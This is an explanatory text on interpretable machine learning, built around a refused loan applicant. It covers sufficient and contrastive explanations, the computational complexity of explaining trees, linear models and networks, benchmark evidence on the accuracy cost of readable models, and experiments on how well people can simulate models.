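Ana does not need the whole calculation behind her refusal if someone can tell her which of her facts were enough to guarantee it, and which would have to change for the bank to approve her. Both questions have exact answers for every model, even an opaque one, because the answers depend only on what the model decides for each possible applicant. The computation needed to find them varies greatly between models, and theorists have proved a good deal about how much is needed.

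### Sufficient reasons and contrastive sets

Under the bank's four-question tree, Ana's refusal has two sufficient reasons, {income, debts} and {debts, years}. Every possible applicant who shares the facts in either set would also be refused, but removing any fact from a set would break that guarantee.

A set of facts is contrastive if changing only those facts can reverse the decision and no smaller part of the set would be enough. Ana has two contrastive sets, {debts} and {income, years}.

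These two lists determine each other, a duality that Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) describe in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*. Changing a set of facts can reverse a refusal only if the set includes at least one fact from every sufficient reason, because any sufficient reason left unchanged still guarantees the refusal. If Ana's changes do include a fact from every sufficient reason, the facts she leaves alone don't guarantee the refusal, so some new values for the facts she changes must lead to approval.

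If she raises her income to 32, the tree still refuses her, because the reason {debts, years} still holds. If she cuts her debts to 10, neither reason holds and the tree approves her. The same happens if she raises her income to 32 and stays in the job for another year.

Ana's path through the tree tests only income and debts, so it can mislead her about what a raise would do. Izza and colleagues prove that a contrastive set read off a path is always part of a real one but may leave out features. In Ana's case, the path gives only {income} from the real set {income, years}.

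Under the bank's linear support vector machine, Ana could be approved by changing only her income (to 32), only her debts or only her time in the job. Each of these three facts is a contrastive set by itself, so by the duality a sufficient reason has to include all three. Ana's refusal therefore has the longest sufficient reason under the model that gives her the most ways to be approved.

A contrastive set guarantees only that some change to its features would reverse the decision, and that change may be absurd. The kernel machine would approve Ana if her income rose from 28 to 29, but also if it fell to 22, because she would then no longer resemble the customer who defaulted. The duality also does not account for whether she can make the change. It is still a useful check on advice, and *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) applies it to explanations written by language models.

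### Redundant tests in trees

A path through a tree always guarantees the decision at its end, but it may include tests that the guarantee doesn't need. Suppose the bank refused everyone who owed more than 10 thousand, and used income only to decide about people with smaller debts. If its tree tested income first, Ana's path would still be "income below 30, debts above 10". The income test would not help explain her refusal, because her debts alone would guarantee it.

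Even the bank's original two-question tree had a redundant test. It checked the debts of Ana's colleague before approving him, although his four years' service alone guaranteed approval. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) shows the same pattern in a tree trained on a textbook dataset about when to play tennis. One path tests for high humidity and then for an overcast sky, but the tree predicts play under an overcast sky at any humidity.

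In a 2022 paper, Izza and colleagues measured how often this happens in trees trained on 67 public datasets with two programs. One, from the company Interpretable AI, is designed to produce readable trees, which they limited to six questions deep. The other was an older program called ITI. On average, 32.1 per cent of the paths in Interpretable AI's trees and 46.9 per cent of those in ITI's contained a redundant test. In one Interpretable AI tree built from lending data, 73 per cent of the 23 paths had at least one, and those paths covered 80 per cent of all possible combinations of inputs. About a quarter of the inputs on those paths were redundant.

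A decision tree can contain redundant tests even when an algorithm has searched for the best small tree. In published examples from two such algorithms, GOSDT and its predecessor OSDT, between 55 and 75 per cent of the paths had redundant tests. One OSDT tree, which predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, has only five paths, and three of them contain redundant tests. In a large ITI tree for thyroid disease, the result of a path of length 40 could be explained with five or six inputs.

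Some redundancy is unavoidable. Suppose a bank refuses anyone who shows at least one of ten warning signs. A tree has to check the signs one at a time, so an applicant who shows only the last sign checked goes through ten tests, although that sign alone guarantees the refusal. Izza and colleagues prove that this happens whatever order the tree uses, and that the number of unnecessary tests grows with the number of signs.

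They conclude that people should not call decision trees interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. The condition matters because a path with a redundant test still guarantees the prediction. The harm comes when a reader thinks the redundant test is important and acts on it.

Redundant tests are also quick to remove. A program drops one test from a path and checks whether an applicant who meets the remaining tests could reach a different decision anywhere in the tree. If so, it restores the test. It then moves on to the next one. For the trees from Interpretable AI's program, removing the redundancy took 0.06 seconds per tree on average, compared with 70 seconds for training. The findings are therefore a weak argument against using trees, though they are a good argument against sending applicants paths with the redundant tests left in.

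### How the work grows with the model

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) uses questions of this kind to compare families of models. In the paper, one family counts as more interpretable than another, for a given question, if a computer needs fundamentally less work to answer that question for the first family. The paper covers decision diagrams, which are like trees except that branches may merge; perceptrons, which add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold; and networks with one or more layers of units between input and output. A trained linear support vector machine has the same form as a perceptron, so the results for perceptrons apply to it.

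The comparison uses standard classes of difficulty. A problem can be solved in polynomial time if the work needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes, and coNP contains those for which it can quickly check a proof that the answer is no. The hardest problems in each class are called complete, and theorists widely believe that no method solves all cases of them in polynomial time. Σ₂ᵖ is believed to be harder still, because even checking a proposed solution may require solving a coNP problem. #P contains problems of counting solutions rather than finding one.

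| Question about a decision | Decision diagram or tree | Perceptron or linear support vector machine | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest number of facts that must change to reverse it? | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Do these particular facts guarantee it? | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| What is the shortest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
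| How many of the possible applicants who share these facts would the model approve? | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The proofs assume yes-or-no inputs. For a linear model with such inputs, finding the shortest sufficient reason, meaning the smallest set of facts that guarantees the decision, takes little more than sorting. Suppose a scorecard starts every applicant at 4 points, subtracts 5 for high debts, 3 for low income and 1 for a new job, and refuses anyone below zero. All three apply to Ana. A program ranks them by the points they subtract and adds them to the reason, starting with the largest, until she would be refused even if everything else were in her favour. High debts alone leave her at −1, so the reason needs only that one fact.

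In a tree, how much a fact contributes depends on which other facts are in the reason, so the facts have no fixed ranking. Removing facts one at a time quickly produces a reason in which every remaining fact is needed, but removing them in a different order might have produced a shorter one. Finding the shortest reason is NP-complete.

Counting, by contrast, is easier for a tree than for a linear model. In a tree, a program can count the applicants who reach each leaf and add up the counts. In a linear model, many combinations of facts can lead to nearly the same total, and with fifty yes-or-no inputs there are about a quadrillion combinations. Barceló and colleagues show that a computer can still quickly find a close estimate of the count for a linear model, or the exact count if all the weights are small whole numbers, as on most scorecards. Under standard assumptions, neither can be done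 quickly for multilayer networks.

Networks are hard to explain because they can compute any logical formula. If two inputs x and y are each 0 or 1, the unit max(0, x + y − 1) outputs 1 only when both are 1, so it computes "and". The unit max(0, 1 − x) computes "not". An engineer can combine such units into a network that represents any logic puzzle. Working out what would change the network's output can then be as hard as solving the puzzle.

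These results support part of the usual ranking of models. Trees are easier to explain than networks on all four questions, and linear models are easier to explain than networks on three. But the results give no reason to rank either trees or linear models above the other, since each is easier on one question.

These results also do not separate shallow networks from deep ones, because the hardness proofs already hold for networks with only a few layers. Barceló and colleagues found a difference by using a finer theory of difficulty. For example, they show that finding the smallest change to an input that alters the output is easier for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36. This result requires the weights to have limited precision and assumes, as theorists do, that certain classes of problems are distinct.

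### Forests, and models as a whole

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) shows that when decision trees vote as a forest, every question in the table becomes as hard as it is for a multilayer network. So does computing exact Shapley values, the scores that SHAP estimates for each input. With independent inputs, computing them takes polynomial time for a single tree but is #P-hard for a forest that votes.

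Bassan and colleagues show that several of the problems take polynomial time when the number of trees is small and fixed. An applicant ends up at one leaf in each tree, so a program has at most 8,000 combinations of leaves to check for three trees with twenty leaves each, and about ten trillion for ten such trees. If the number of trees is not limited, the problems stay hard even when every tree has a fixed, small size.

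Linear models lose their advantage much sooner, because combining two of them is enough to make the questions hard. Suppose a bank approves applicants only if one linear model gives a total of at least 100 and another, with the same weights, gives a total of at most 100. An applicant then needs a total of exactly 100. Finding facts whose weights add up to an exact total is a classic hard problem, even though each model is simple by itself.

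An engineer may want to know which inputs affect the decision for at least one applicant, for instance to confirm that a model never uses gender. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) defines a global sufficient reason as a set of inputs that determines the decision for every possible applicant. In the bank's tree, the only such set is income, debts and years together, because each affects the decision for some applicant.

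Bassan and colleagues prove that questions about the whole model are harder to answer than questions about one applicant for linear models, but easier for trees and networks. A single decision can have an enormous number of sufficient reasons, while a model has only one minimal set of inputs that is sufficient for every decision. For a tree, a program can therefore find this set in polynomial time by checking the inputs one at a time and discarding any that never matter.

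For a linear model, finding the smallest global set is coNP-complete. Suppose the bank's score included an input worth only 0.01 points. It would change a decision only if some combination of the other inputs brought the score within 0.01 points of the threshold, and finding such a combination can be very hard. An engineer can therefore read every weight in a linear model without knowing whether the smallest one ever changes a decision.

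### Kernel machines and the use of solvers

None of these classifications covers support vector machines with non-linear kernels, but at least one question about them is hard. A polynomial kernel of degree two can give the score a separate term for every pair of inputs. Deciding whether any combination of yes-or-no inputs lifts such a score above zero is NP-hard in general. The sorting method for linear models fails here because the points that one input contributes depend on the other inputs.

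Developers have mostly relied on rule extraction instead. Some methods in the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* draw boxes or ellipsoids around groups of cases and turn these regions into rules. Unlike a sufficient reason, such a rule comes with no proof that every applicant who fits it gets the same decision.

A more general way to find exact reasons is to translate a model into logical or numerical constraints and give them to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying all of them. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) presents such a method. To test whether Ana's income belongs in the reason, the solver would look for an applicant with the same debts and years whom the model approves. If there were none, income could be left out. The method works for any model that a suitable solver can represent.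 This includes networks built from max(0, …) units, but the exponentials in an RBF kernel are hard for common solvers to handle.

Ignatiev and colleagues reported that their method scaled well on well-known datasets. Four years later, however, *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) concluded that exact explanation still did not scale to neural networks in practice. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), a survey of the field, separates models for which finding one exact explanation is tractable from those for which it is hard.

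### A network that makes a tree's decisions

*A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks* (Kumar, 2026) shows that it is much easier for a network to match a tree's decisions than its form. This matters because a bank might want to train a network that behaves like a tree, since trees are easier to explain. The paper studies networks with a single layer of units, which may be infinitely wide. It measures their complexity by how sharply their output bends, which is closely tied to the size of the weights.

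A tree's output can jump, for example from 0 for incomes below 30 thousand euros to 1 for incomes at or above that. A network of max(0, …) units can replace the jump with a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 over w thousand euros. The slope changes by 1/w at the bottom of the ramp and again at the top, so the ramp's complexity is 2/w. A ramp one thousand euros wide has a complexity of 2, one ten euros wide has a complexity of 200, and an exact jump would need infinite complexity.

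Kumar proves that trees with more than one input usually have infinite complexity, even when ramps replace their jumps. Blurring the whole tree evenly in every direction makes the complexity finite, but Kumar's bound on it grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

The result changes if only the decisions have to match. For a tree that approves everyone inside a box, such as a range of incomes combined with a range of debts, Kumar constructs a smooth score of finite complexity that reaches 1 inside the box and nowhere else. A bank that approves applicants at 1 or above would make the same decisions as the tree. The score would still differ from the tree's yes-or-no output, so an engineer could not read the tree's questions from the score's slopes. Kumar's proofs do not extend to deep networks, and they concern how well networks can copy trees rather than how hard either is to explain.

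### Worst cases and human readers

A proof that a problem is NP-complete concerns how the work grows with the size of the model in the hardest cases. It does not mean that any particular model is hard to explain. If a bank's network used twenty yes-or-no facts, a computer could run all 1,048,576 possible applicants through it and answer every question in the table exactly. The proofs matter more for a network that takes in photographs with thousands of pixels, or for a large forest with hundreds of inputs. Even then, typical cases may be easier than the worst ones. Barceló and colleagues list their focus on worst cases as a limitation, and suggest looking for features that better predict how hard a model is to explain in practice.

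They also do not claim that computational difficulty is the right definition of interpretability, since most definitions refer to human understanding. How hard a model is for a computer to explain can differ greatly from how hard it is for a person to understand. If the bank used a tree with a million leaves, a computer could quickly find what Ana should change, but no loan officer could read the tree. The bank's two-unit network belongs to a family of models whose worst cases are hard for a computer, yet anyone with a calculator can work through it.

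An exact answer may not help its reader either. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* warns that sufficient reasons can be too long for human decision-makers to take in, and that computing the shortest ones is not a realistic solution. For a linear model with forty inputs, the only sufficient reason for a close refusal might consist of all forty input values. A letter listing them would be correct, but the applicant would learn little that was not already on the application form.

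## How much accuracy a readable model costs

An opaque model may be worth using if it makes fewer mistakes. If Ana would have repaid the loan, a more accurate model might have approved her, and she would probably have preferred that to a clear explanation of why she was refused. The case for readable models therefore depends partly on how many extra mistakes they make, if any.

### The two positions

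Leo Breiman (2001), who helped create CART and later invented random forests, argued that simple models usually predict less accurately than complex ones. He gave trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction, while forests got an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. He advised researchers to aim for accuracy first and then try to understand why the model worked.

The essay compares forests with single CART trees on ten datasets, and the forests made fewer errors on every one. The results for five of them were:

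| Dataset | Forest errors (%) | Single tree errors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.9 | 5.9 |
| Diabetes | 24.2 | 25.3 |
| Types of glass | 22.0 | 30.4 |
| Letters | 3.4 | 12.4 |
| Handwritten digits | 6.2 | 17.1 |

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She argues that deep networks, boosted trees and random forests often do no better than much simpler models on well-prepared tabular data with meaningful fields. After working on many high-stakes problems in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, Rudin had not yet found one that required an opaque model.

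Rudin (2025) adds in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that Breiman judged simple models by poor examples. CART's greedy choices can miss a much better tree. A linear model cannot capture how a released prisoner's risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off.

Rudin's preferred alternatives are optimised trees and generalised additive models. An additive model for Ana's bank would have the form

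score = f(income) + g(debts) + h(years in job)

where f, g and h can be curves of any shape. The explainable boosting machine, with its printed charts, is one example. Linear models and scorecards also belong to this family, as *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) sets out, so a well-trained additive model has more freedom to fit the data than either.

Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, put a similar objection to Breiman at the time. He had tried many ways of making a scorecard more complex, and none improved its results on new cases. The scorecard also slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman answered that Fair Isaac's method was an exception.

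### Why an accurate simple model may exist

Rudin's explanation starts from Breiman's observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses tell conflicting stories about the same events. For example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five inputs out of thirty for a linear model, and many of the resulting models may have errors within 1 per cent of the lowest. Rudin uses the term "Rashomon set" for the models whose accuracy is close to the best. If this set is large and varied, it probably contains a model that people can read.

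The set tends to be large when outcomes are noisy, meaning that the inputs do not determine them. Suppose that 1,000 applicants share Ana's three figures and 600 of them would default. No model can tell from these figures who will default, so the most accurate choice is to refuse everyone and be wrong about 400 people. A tree, a kernel machine and a network that all refuse them are equally accurate for this group. A more complicated model could fit chance patterns in the bank's past loans, but those patterns would not recur among new applicants. Developers working with noisy data therefore have to limit their models' complexity, and many of the remaining models perform about equally well.

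Models can be represented as points in a space, with two models close together if they give similar outputs. Suppose that the Rashomon set includes a complex model and every model within a certain distance of it. If simple models are spread densely enough through the space, at least one will lie within that distance and so be nearly as accurate. For example, a curve for income with a dozen small bends may be close to a curve with only one bend.

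This argument requires enough noise and a family of simple models that can approximate the complex ones. Even then, it shows only that an accurate simple model probably exists, and finding it may take a long search.

Breiman's own results partly fit the argument. On the diabetes data, where even the forest was wrong about a quarter of the time, the single tree's error rate was only one percentage point higher. On handwritten digits, which are much more predictable, the gap was eleven points. The glass data does not fit, because the forest made many errors there but its error rate was still more than eight points lower than the tree's.

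### What the benchmarks measured

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites older work by the statistician David Hand, who found that simple models often achieve more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones. But the remaining 10 per cent can matter. If a complex model could reduce a bank's error rate from 30 to 10 per cent, a simple model with nine-tenths of that improvement would reduce it to 12 per cent.

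A more direct comparison covers 90 tabular datasets, some real and some simulated, each with two possible outcomes. The readable models were decision trees, logistic regression and rule lists, each with at most seven elements, such as leaves, rules or weights. The researchers chose seven because of psychological research on how much people can hold in mind. The opaque models were random forests, support vector machines with RBF kernels and neural networks with one hidden layer. Trees, rule lists and linear models with more than 50 elements also counted as opaque.

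The opaque models were significantly better overall, and the best of them beat the best readable model on 62 of the 90 datasets. The gap was small on most datasets but very large on a few, and the readable models clearly won on a few others. The opaque models tended to have a larger advantage when a flat boundary separated the outcomes poorly. Their advantage tended to be smaller when more of the data was irrelevant to the outcome, as Rudin's argument about noise would predict.

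The design probably exaggerates how often opaque models win. For each dataset, the researchers picked the best model of each type by its score on the test cases. This favours the opaque models because there were more of them, just as the highest of six dice rolls tends to beat the highest of three. The readable models also included no additive models or optimised trees, though the opaque ones included no boosted trees, which are often among the most accurate models for tabular data.

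The researchers also trained small models to imitate the best opaque model, as in rule extraction, instead of learning from the original outcomes. On average, the imitating models were slightly more accurate than small models trained on the outcomes, possibly because the opaque model had filtered out some of the noise.

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, tested the additive models that were missing from that comparison. They compared seven kinds with seven commonly used models on twenty tabular datasets, in 68,500 runs. They concluded that there was no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, though an opaque model could still be the most accurate on some of the datasets.

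*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* is larger, comparing sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets, but it includes no opaque models, so it cannot measure how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable one. For predicting quantities such as prices, it found a fairly stable ranking, led by explainable boosting machines and by symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. For classification, which includes decisions such as Ana's, it found no stable ranking, and the properties of a dataset did not reliably predict which method would do best. A bank that tries only one readable method may therefore blame readability for a loss of accuracy that another readable method would have avoided.

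### The credit-risk contest

In 2018 Fair Isaac, by then called FICO, ran a public contest on a problem similar to Ana's. Entrants received about 10,000 applications from homeowners for credit secured on their homes, each with 23 inputs. They had to predict whether each customer would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. According to Rudin, the organisers told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards.

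Rudin's team submitted a readable model instead and won a special award for it. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) describe it in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*. They divided the inputs into ten groups, such as late payments and length of credit history. A small additive model estimates the risk from each group, and a weighted sum combines the ten estimates.

The small models use yes-or-no conditions in place of the original numbers. One input is a credit bureau's rating, on which higher is better. The model adds 0.782 risk points if the rating is below 64, 0.748 if it is below 71, 0.595 if it is below 76 and 0.768 if it is below 81, and then subtracts 1.094. An applicant with a rating of 33 meets all four conditions and gets 1.799 points. Because no condition can subtract points, a lower rating can never reduce an applicant's risk points. The bank's kernel machine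 had no such safeguard and would have approved Ana on a much lower income.

Chen and colleagues trained most of the competing models twice, once on the original inputs and once on the yes-or-no conditions. Each figure below is the average of ten tests, each on a tenth of the data, which was left out of training.

| Model | Correct with original inputs (%) | Correct with yes-or-no conditions (%) |
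|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | – | 73.8 |
| Logistic regression | 69.9 | 73.1 |
| CART tree | 70.2 | 71.2 |
| Linear support vector machine | 70.0 | 72.0 |
| RBF support vector machine | 69.7 | 72.7 |
| Random forest | 67.9 | 69.7 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 70.9 | 73.2 |
| Two-layer neural network | 68.4 | 73.1 |

The additive model was the most accurate, but it beat XGBoost by only 0.6 points, and each model's accuracy typically varied by two points or more between tests. This suggests that the best readable and opaque models did about equally well. The network with eight layers of the same kind of unit got 72.2 per cent right, so extra depth did not help.

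Preparing the inputs affected accuracy more than the choice of model did. It raised XGBoost's accuracy by 2.3 points and the two-layer network's by 4.7. With the original inputs, XGBoost was a point ahead of logistic regression, so a bank that skipped this preparation could have concluded that a readable model had to be less accurate. A later version of the additive model, with only 21 conditions, was correct about 72.3 per cent of the time.

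### Newer models for tabular data

The opaque models have improved since the contest. Boosted trees were long the strongest models for tabular data, and they still outperformed standard deep networks in a 2022 comparison by Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, cited in *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025). But *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark that its creators plan to keep updating, has since tested 16 models on 51 real datasets of small to medium size. Newer networks called TabM and RealMLP matched or outperformed boosted trees, as did pretrained models on small datasets.

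TabPFN is the best-known pretrained model of this kind. Its developers trained a large network on a huge number of artificial tables. A bank could give it a table of past loans together with Ana's application, and without further training it would predict whether she would repay. This saves the bank work but leaves it with no rule to read, because the prediction comes from passing the whole table through the network.

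The bank cannot tell from these rankings how much accuracy it would give up by choosing a readable model. *Position* (2026), a paper about the evidence behind state-of-the-art claims, explains that TabArena's main leaderboard uses Elo ratings, which are based on how often one model beats another. A model that won on every dataset by a hundredth of a point would have a very high rating, but its advantage would hardly matter to a bank.

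TabArena's results also depend on combining several versions of a model with different settings, which the paper found essential for showing what each model can do. Combining small trees this way would produce a forest, which is harder to read than a single small tree. Additive models can stay readable when combined, because the average of several curves for income is still one curve.

The contest result therefore applies only to comparisons with models of its time. Rudin's argument suggests that a newer model would gain little accuracy on data as noisy as loan repayments, but only a new test on the same data could confirm this.

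### Images, text and networks built to be readable

Image recognition involves less noise than predicting loan repayment. Rudin points out that a photograph that contains a chair always contains a chair, whereas two applicants with identical figures may differ in whether they repay. When there is little noise, a more complex model can keep finding real patterns rather than coincidences. Images and text also give simple models few useful inputs, because a single pixel or word means little by itself.

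*A Machine Learning Model Selection Considering Tradeoffs between Accuracy and Interpretability* (2022) compares the same kinds of model on medical records and on images.

| Model | Diabetes records, correct (%) | Handwritten digits, correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 75.4 | 79.0 |
| Neural network | 75.7 | 94.9 |
| Support vector machine | 77.1 | 96.0 |

The paper measures interpretability by the number of operations a person would need to work out one prediction by hand. On the diabetes records, this was 27 for the tree and 5,712 for the support vector machine. But the tree's 27 operations cover only one path, which is thirteen questions deep. The tree for the digits was 75 questions deep, which made it too large to read as a whole, and it still got a fifth of the images wrong.

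Some researchers try to make the network itself readable. Prototype networks, which Rudin describes, compare parts of a new image with parts of training images. To identify a bird, the network might match its head, throat and feathers to those of known sparrows, then add up the weighted similarities. These comparisons are part of the calculation rather than an explanation added afterwards, and the networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on. A reader still cannot fully check the comparisons, because the network also learns its own measure of similarity. It can show that two patches of feathers matched without showing whether they matched on colour, texture or shape.

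XNNTab, by Elhadri and colleagues, applies a related idea to tabular data. It trains an ordinary network, then a second one that re-expresses the first network's internal features as combinations of entries in a dictionary. Each entry is meant to have a single meaning. Another program looks for a rule that describes the training cases in which an entry is most active, such as "unmarried, under 38 and with little education". The final score is a weighted sum of the entries.

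The table gives results for four of the seven datasets tested. The scores run from 0 to 1 and give each outcome equal weight, however rare.

| Dataset | Decision tree | XNNTab | XGBoost | Entries active per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 0.645 | 0.700 | 0.716 | 19 |
| Spam | 0.915 | 0.948 | 0.957 | 3.3 |
| Gestures | 0.448 | 0.634 | 0.638 | 32 |
| Forest cover | 0.844 | 0.878 | 0.942 | 115 |

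XNNTab beat the decision tree on all seven datasets and lost to XGBoost on six, usually by a small margin. On the credit data, an explanation would involve 19 entries, each with a rule of about three conditions, or about 55 in all, so Elhadri and colleagues are too generous in calling XNNTab fully interpretable. Logistic regression scored 0.701 on the same data, so a bank would gain nothing by using XNNTab there.

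The rules are also only partial descriptions. In a dataset about people's incomes, the rule for one entry covered 76 per cent of the cases that strongly activated that entry, and the program found no rule for some entries. Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge that the rule-finding step is post-hoc and sometimes incomplete. So although the weighted sum is exact, the names given to its parts may be wrong for a particular applicant.

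### Weak baselines and convenient datasets

A comparison can favour either side if it includes a poor version of the other. Rudin objects to comparing a tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018, but one of Rudin's own examples has a similar weakness. It compares COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to assess whether defendants will reoffend, with a machine-learned list of three rules. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, but the list was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three.

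This is a good reason not to pay for COMPAS, but it is weaker evidence about opaque models in general, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and, as Rudin notes, it would probably be readable if its owner published it. More direct evidence comes from studies Rudin cites in which readable models predicted reoffending about as well as standard machine learning.

The comparison on 90 datasets and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* draw their datasets from the same public collection, so they are not independent samples of real prediction problems. The first left out every dataset with missing values. The second deleted incomplete rows and columns, and dropped datasets that would have lost too much data. Because of this, neither study can show which kind of model handles missing values better, and real loan files often have them.

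### When a small loss matters

A lender that decides a million applications a year would make 10,000 more mistakes if its accuracy fell by one percentage point. Some would be loans to people who default, and others would be refusals of people who would have repaid. Both count equally toward accuracy, although they harm different people. If an opaque model really avoided those mistakes, the lender would need a strong reason to give it up.

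A benchmark can also miss mistakes that occur only in use. Rudin points out that people sometimes mistype the information COMPAS needs. If they got 1 per cent of entries wrong, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries would contain at least one error, compared with about 3 per cent of forms with three entries. Not every error would change a decision, but the longer form is much more likely to contain one that does.

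A readable model can even help its developers make more accurate predictions. Rudin worked on predicting electrical failures and manhole fires in New York from messy records dating back to the nineteenth century. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent. Engineers who could read the models noticed problems in the records, and correcting these improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did. A benchmark with fixed data cannot measure this advantage.

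This work takes time and expertise. Developers have to agree with specialists on what a readable model should look like, build good inputs and solve harder search problems. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* found that methods which search for small models took significantly longer to train, and called this an "interpretability tax". Rudin accepts that many organisations lack suitable analysts, but argues that when the stakes are high, analysts' time costs less than a flawed model. The bank pays for the analysts, though, while applicants such as Ana bear much of the harm from a flawed model, so the bank may disagree.

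Rudin has proposed two rules that would change the bank's incentives. The stricter rule would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. The milder rule would require any organisation that introduces an opaque model to report how accurate readable alternatives are. The milder rule fits the evidence better, because the accuracy gap varies so much between datasets that Ana's bank cannot use a published average to predict the gap on its own loans. The bank would have to train a good additive model and an optimised tree as well as its opaque model, and test all three on the same applicants.

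## Experiments on how well people understand each kind of model

Researchers have used two kinds of experiments to study how well people understand a model, which its error rate does not measure. Some test understanding with tasks that have right and wrong answers, such as working out what a model will decide. Others ask people to rate how well a model explains its decisions, but people may rate an explanation highly and still be unable to use it correctly. This limitation matters most for support vector machines, because the main experiment that compares them with trees and deep networks collected only ratings.

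### Running a model by hand

*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people could simulate three kinds of model. The researchers recruited 1,000 people through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and analysed the answers of the 930 who correctly answered a simple addition question and said they had made a full effort.

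Each participant did two tasks with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network. First they worked out the model's yes-or-no answer for a set of inputs. Then the researchers changed one input slightly and asked for the new answer, without giving participants space to redo the calculation. This "what if" task resembles Ana's question about whether she would have got the loan with smaller debts.

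The data were artificial and the inputs had names such as a and b, so nobody could answer from general knowledge. Participants saw the tree as a flow chart. For the other two models, they filled in a worksheet with a blank for every multiplication and sum. The network had only three hidden units. Half of the correct answers were "yes", so someone who guessed would get each task right about half the time and both right about a quarter of the time.

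| Model | First task correct | "What if" task correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

Participants did best with trees, both when running the model by hand and when answering "what if" questions. The difference between logistic regression and the network on the first task was too small to be sure of, perhaps because the worksheets looked so similar. On the "what if" task, participants did better with logistic regression. Their 499 correct answers for the network were not significantly better than chance after a correction for the number of tests. People could carry out the network's arithmetic but could not tell what a change would do, which fits Räz's account of why linear models are easier to read than networks.

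The results match the usual ranking in placing trees and linear models above networks, but they put trees clearly ahead of logistic regression, whereas the usual ranking puts linear models first. The arithmetic may explain part of this gap. People using a tree only had to make comparisons, whereas those using the logistic regression worksheet had to multiply by numbers such as −0.09 and then calculate an exponential. The experiment did not include a scorecard with whole-number points, which would be much easier to use.

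Even with trees, more than a third of participants got at least one of the two answers wrong. Slack and colleagues describe their tasks as a lower bound, because the tasks test only whether people can follow the model, and people who can may still not understand much about it.

### Counting the steps

Slack and colleagues also looked for a number that would predict how hard a model is to follow, so that developers would not need a new experiment each time. They counted the operations a computer performs to reach one answer. Each question in a tree takes three operations: looking up the input, checking whether the path has ended, and comparing the input with the cut-off. The leaf adds two more. In their example, reaching an answer takes 17 operations after five questions and 32 after ten. Ana's two-question path would take 8.

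Participants took longer as the number of operations rose, and some needed more than half an hour to work through a network. Trees were the only models for which accuracy clearly fell as the number of operations rose. The logistic regressions and the networks did not overlap in number of operations, so the experiment could not show whether networks are hard because they need more steps or because of how the steps combine. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, which suggests a limit of roughly 100 operations, but they saw no other kind of model of that size.

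*A Machine Learning Model Selection Considering Tradeoffs between Accuracy and Interpretability* extends a similar count to support vector machines. With Ana's three inputs and an RBF kernel, its formula gives 12 operations for each stored customer, so the bank's three-customer machine would need 36 and one with a thousand stored customers would need 12,000. These counts fairly describe the work involved. For a linear machine, however, the formula overstates the work because it also counts operations for every support vector. With 300 support vectors it would give 2,100 operations, although Ana can calculate her score with three multiplications and three additions or subtractions.

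No readers took part in that work, and so far experiments with people clearly support operation counts only for trees.

### The size and drawing of a tree

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, varied the trees themselves. They put 98 questions to researchers, staff and students in computing, of whom 69 took part and 52 answered all the questions. The trees sorted animals into classes such as mammals and reptiles, and had between 3 and 11 leaves. Four of the tasks had correct answers.

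| Task | Correct (%) | Mean time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Find the class of an animal | 97.6 | 17.8 |
| Say which facts must change, must stay the same or do not matter for the animal to get a different class | 87.7 | 27.3 |
| Check whether a statement agrees with the tree | 96.0 | 15.9 |
| Find the property that sets a few members of a class apart | 72.8 | 25.9 |

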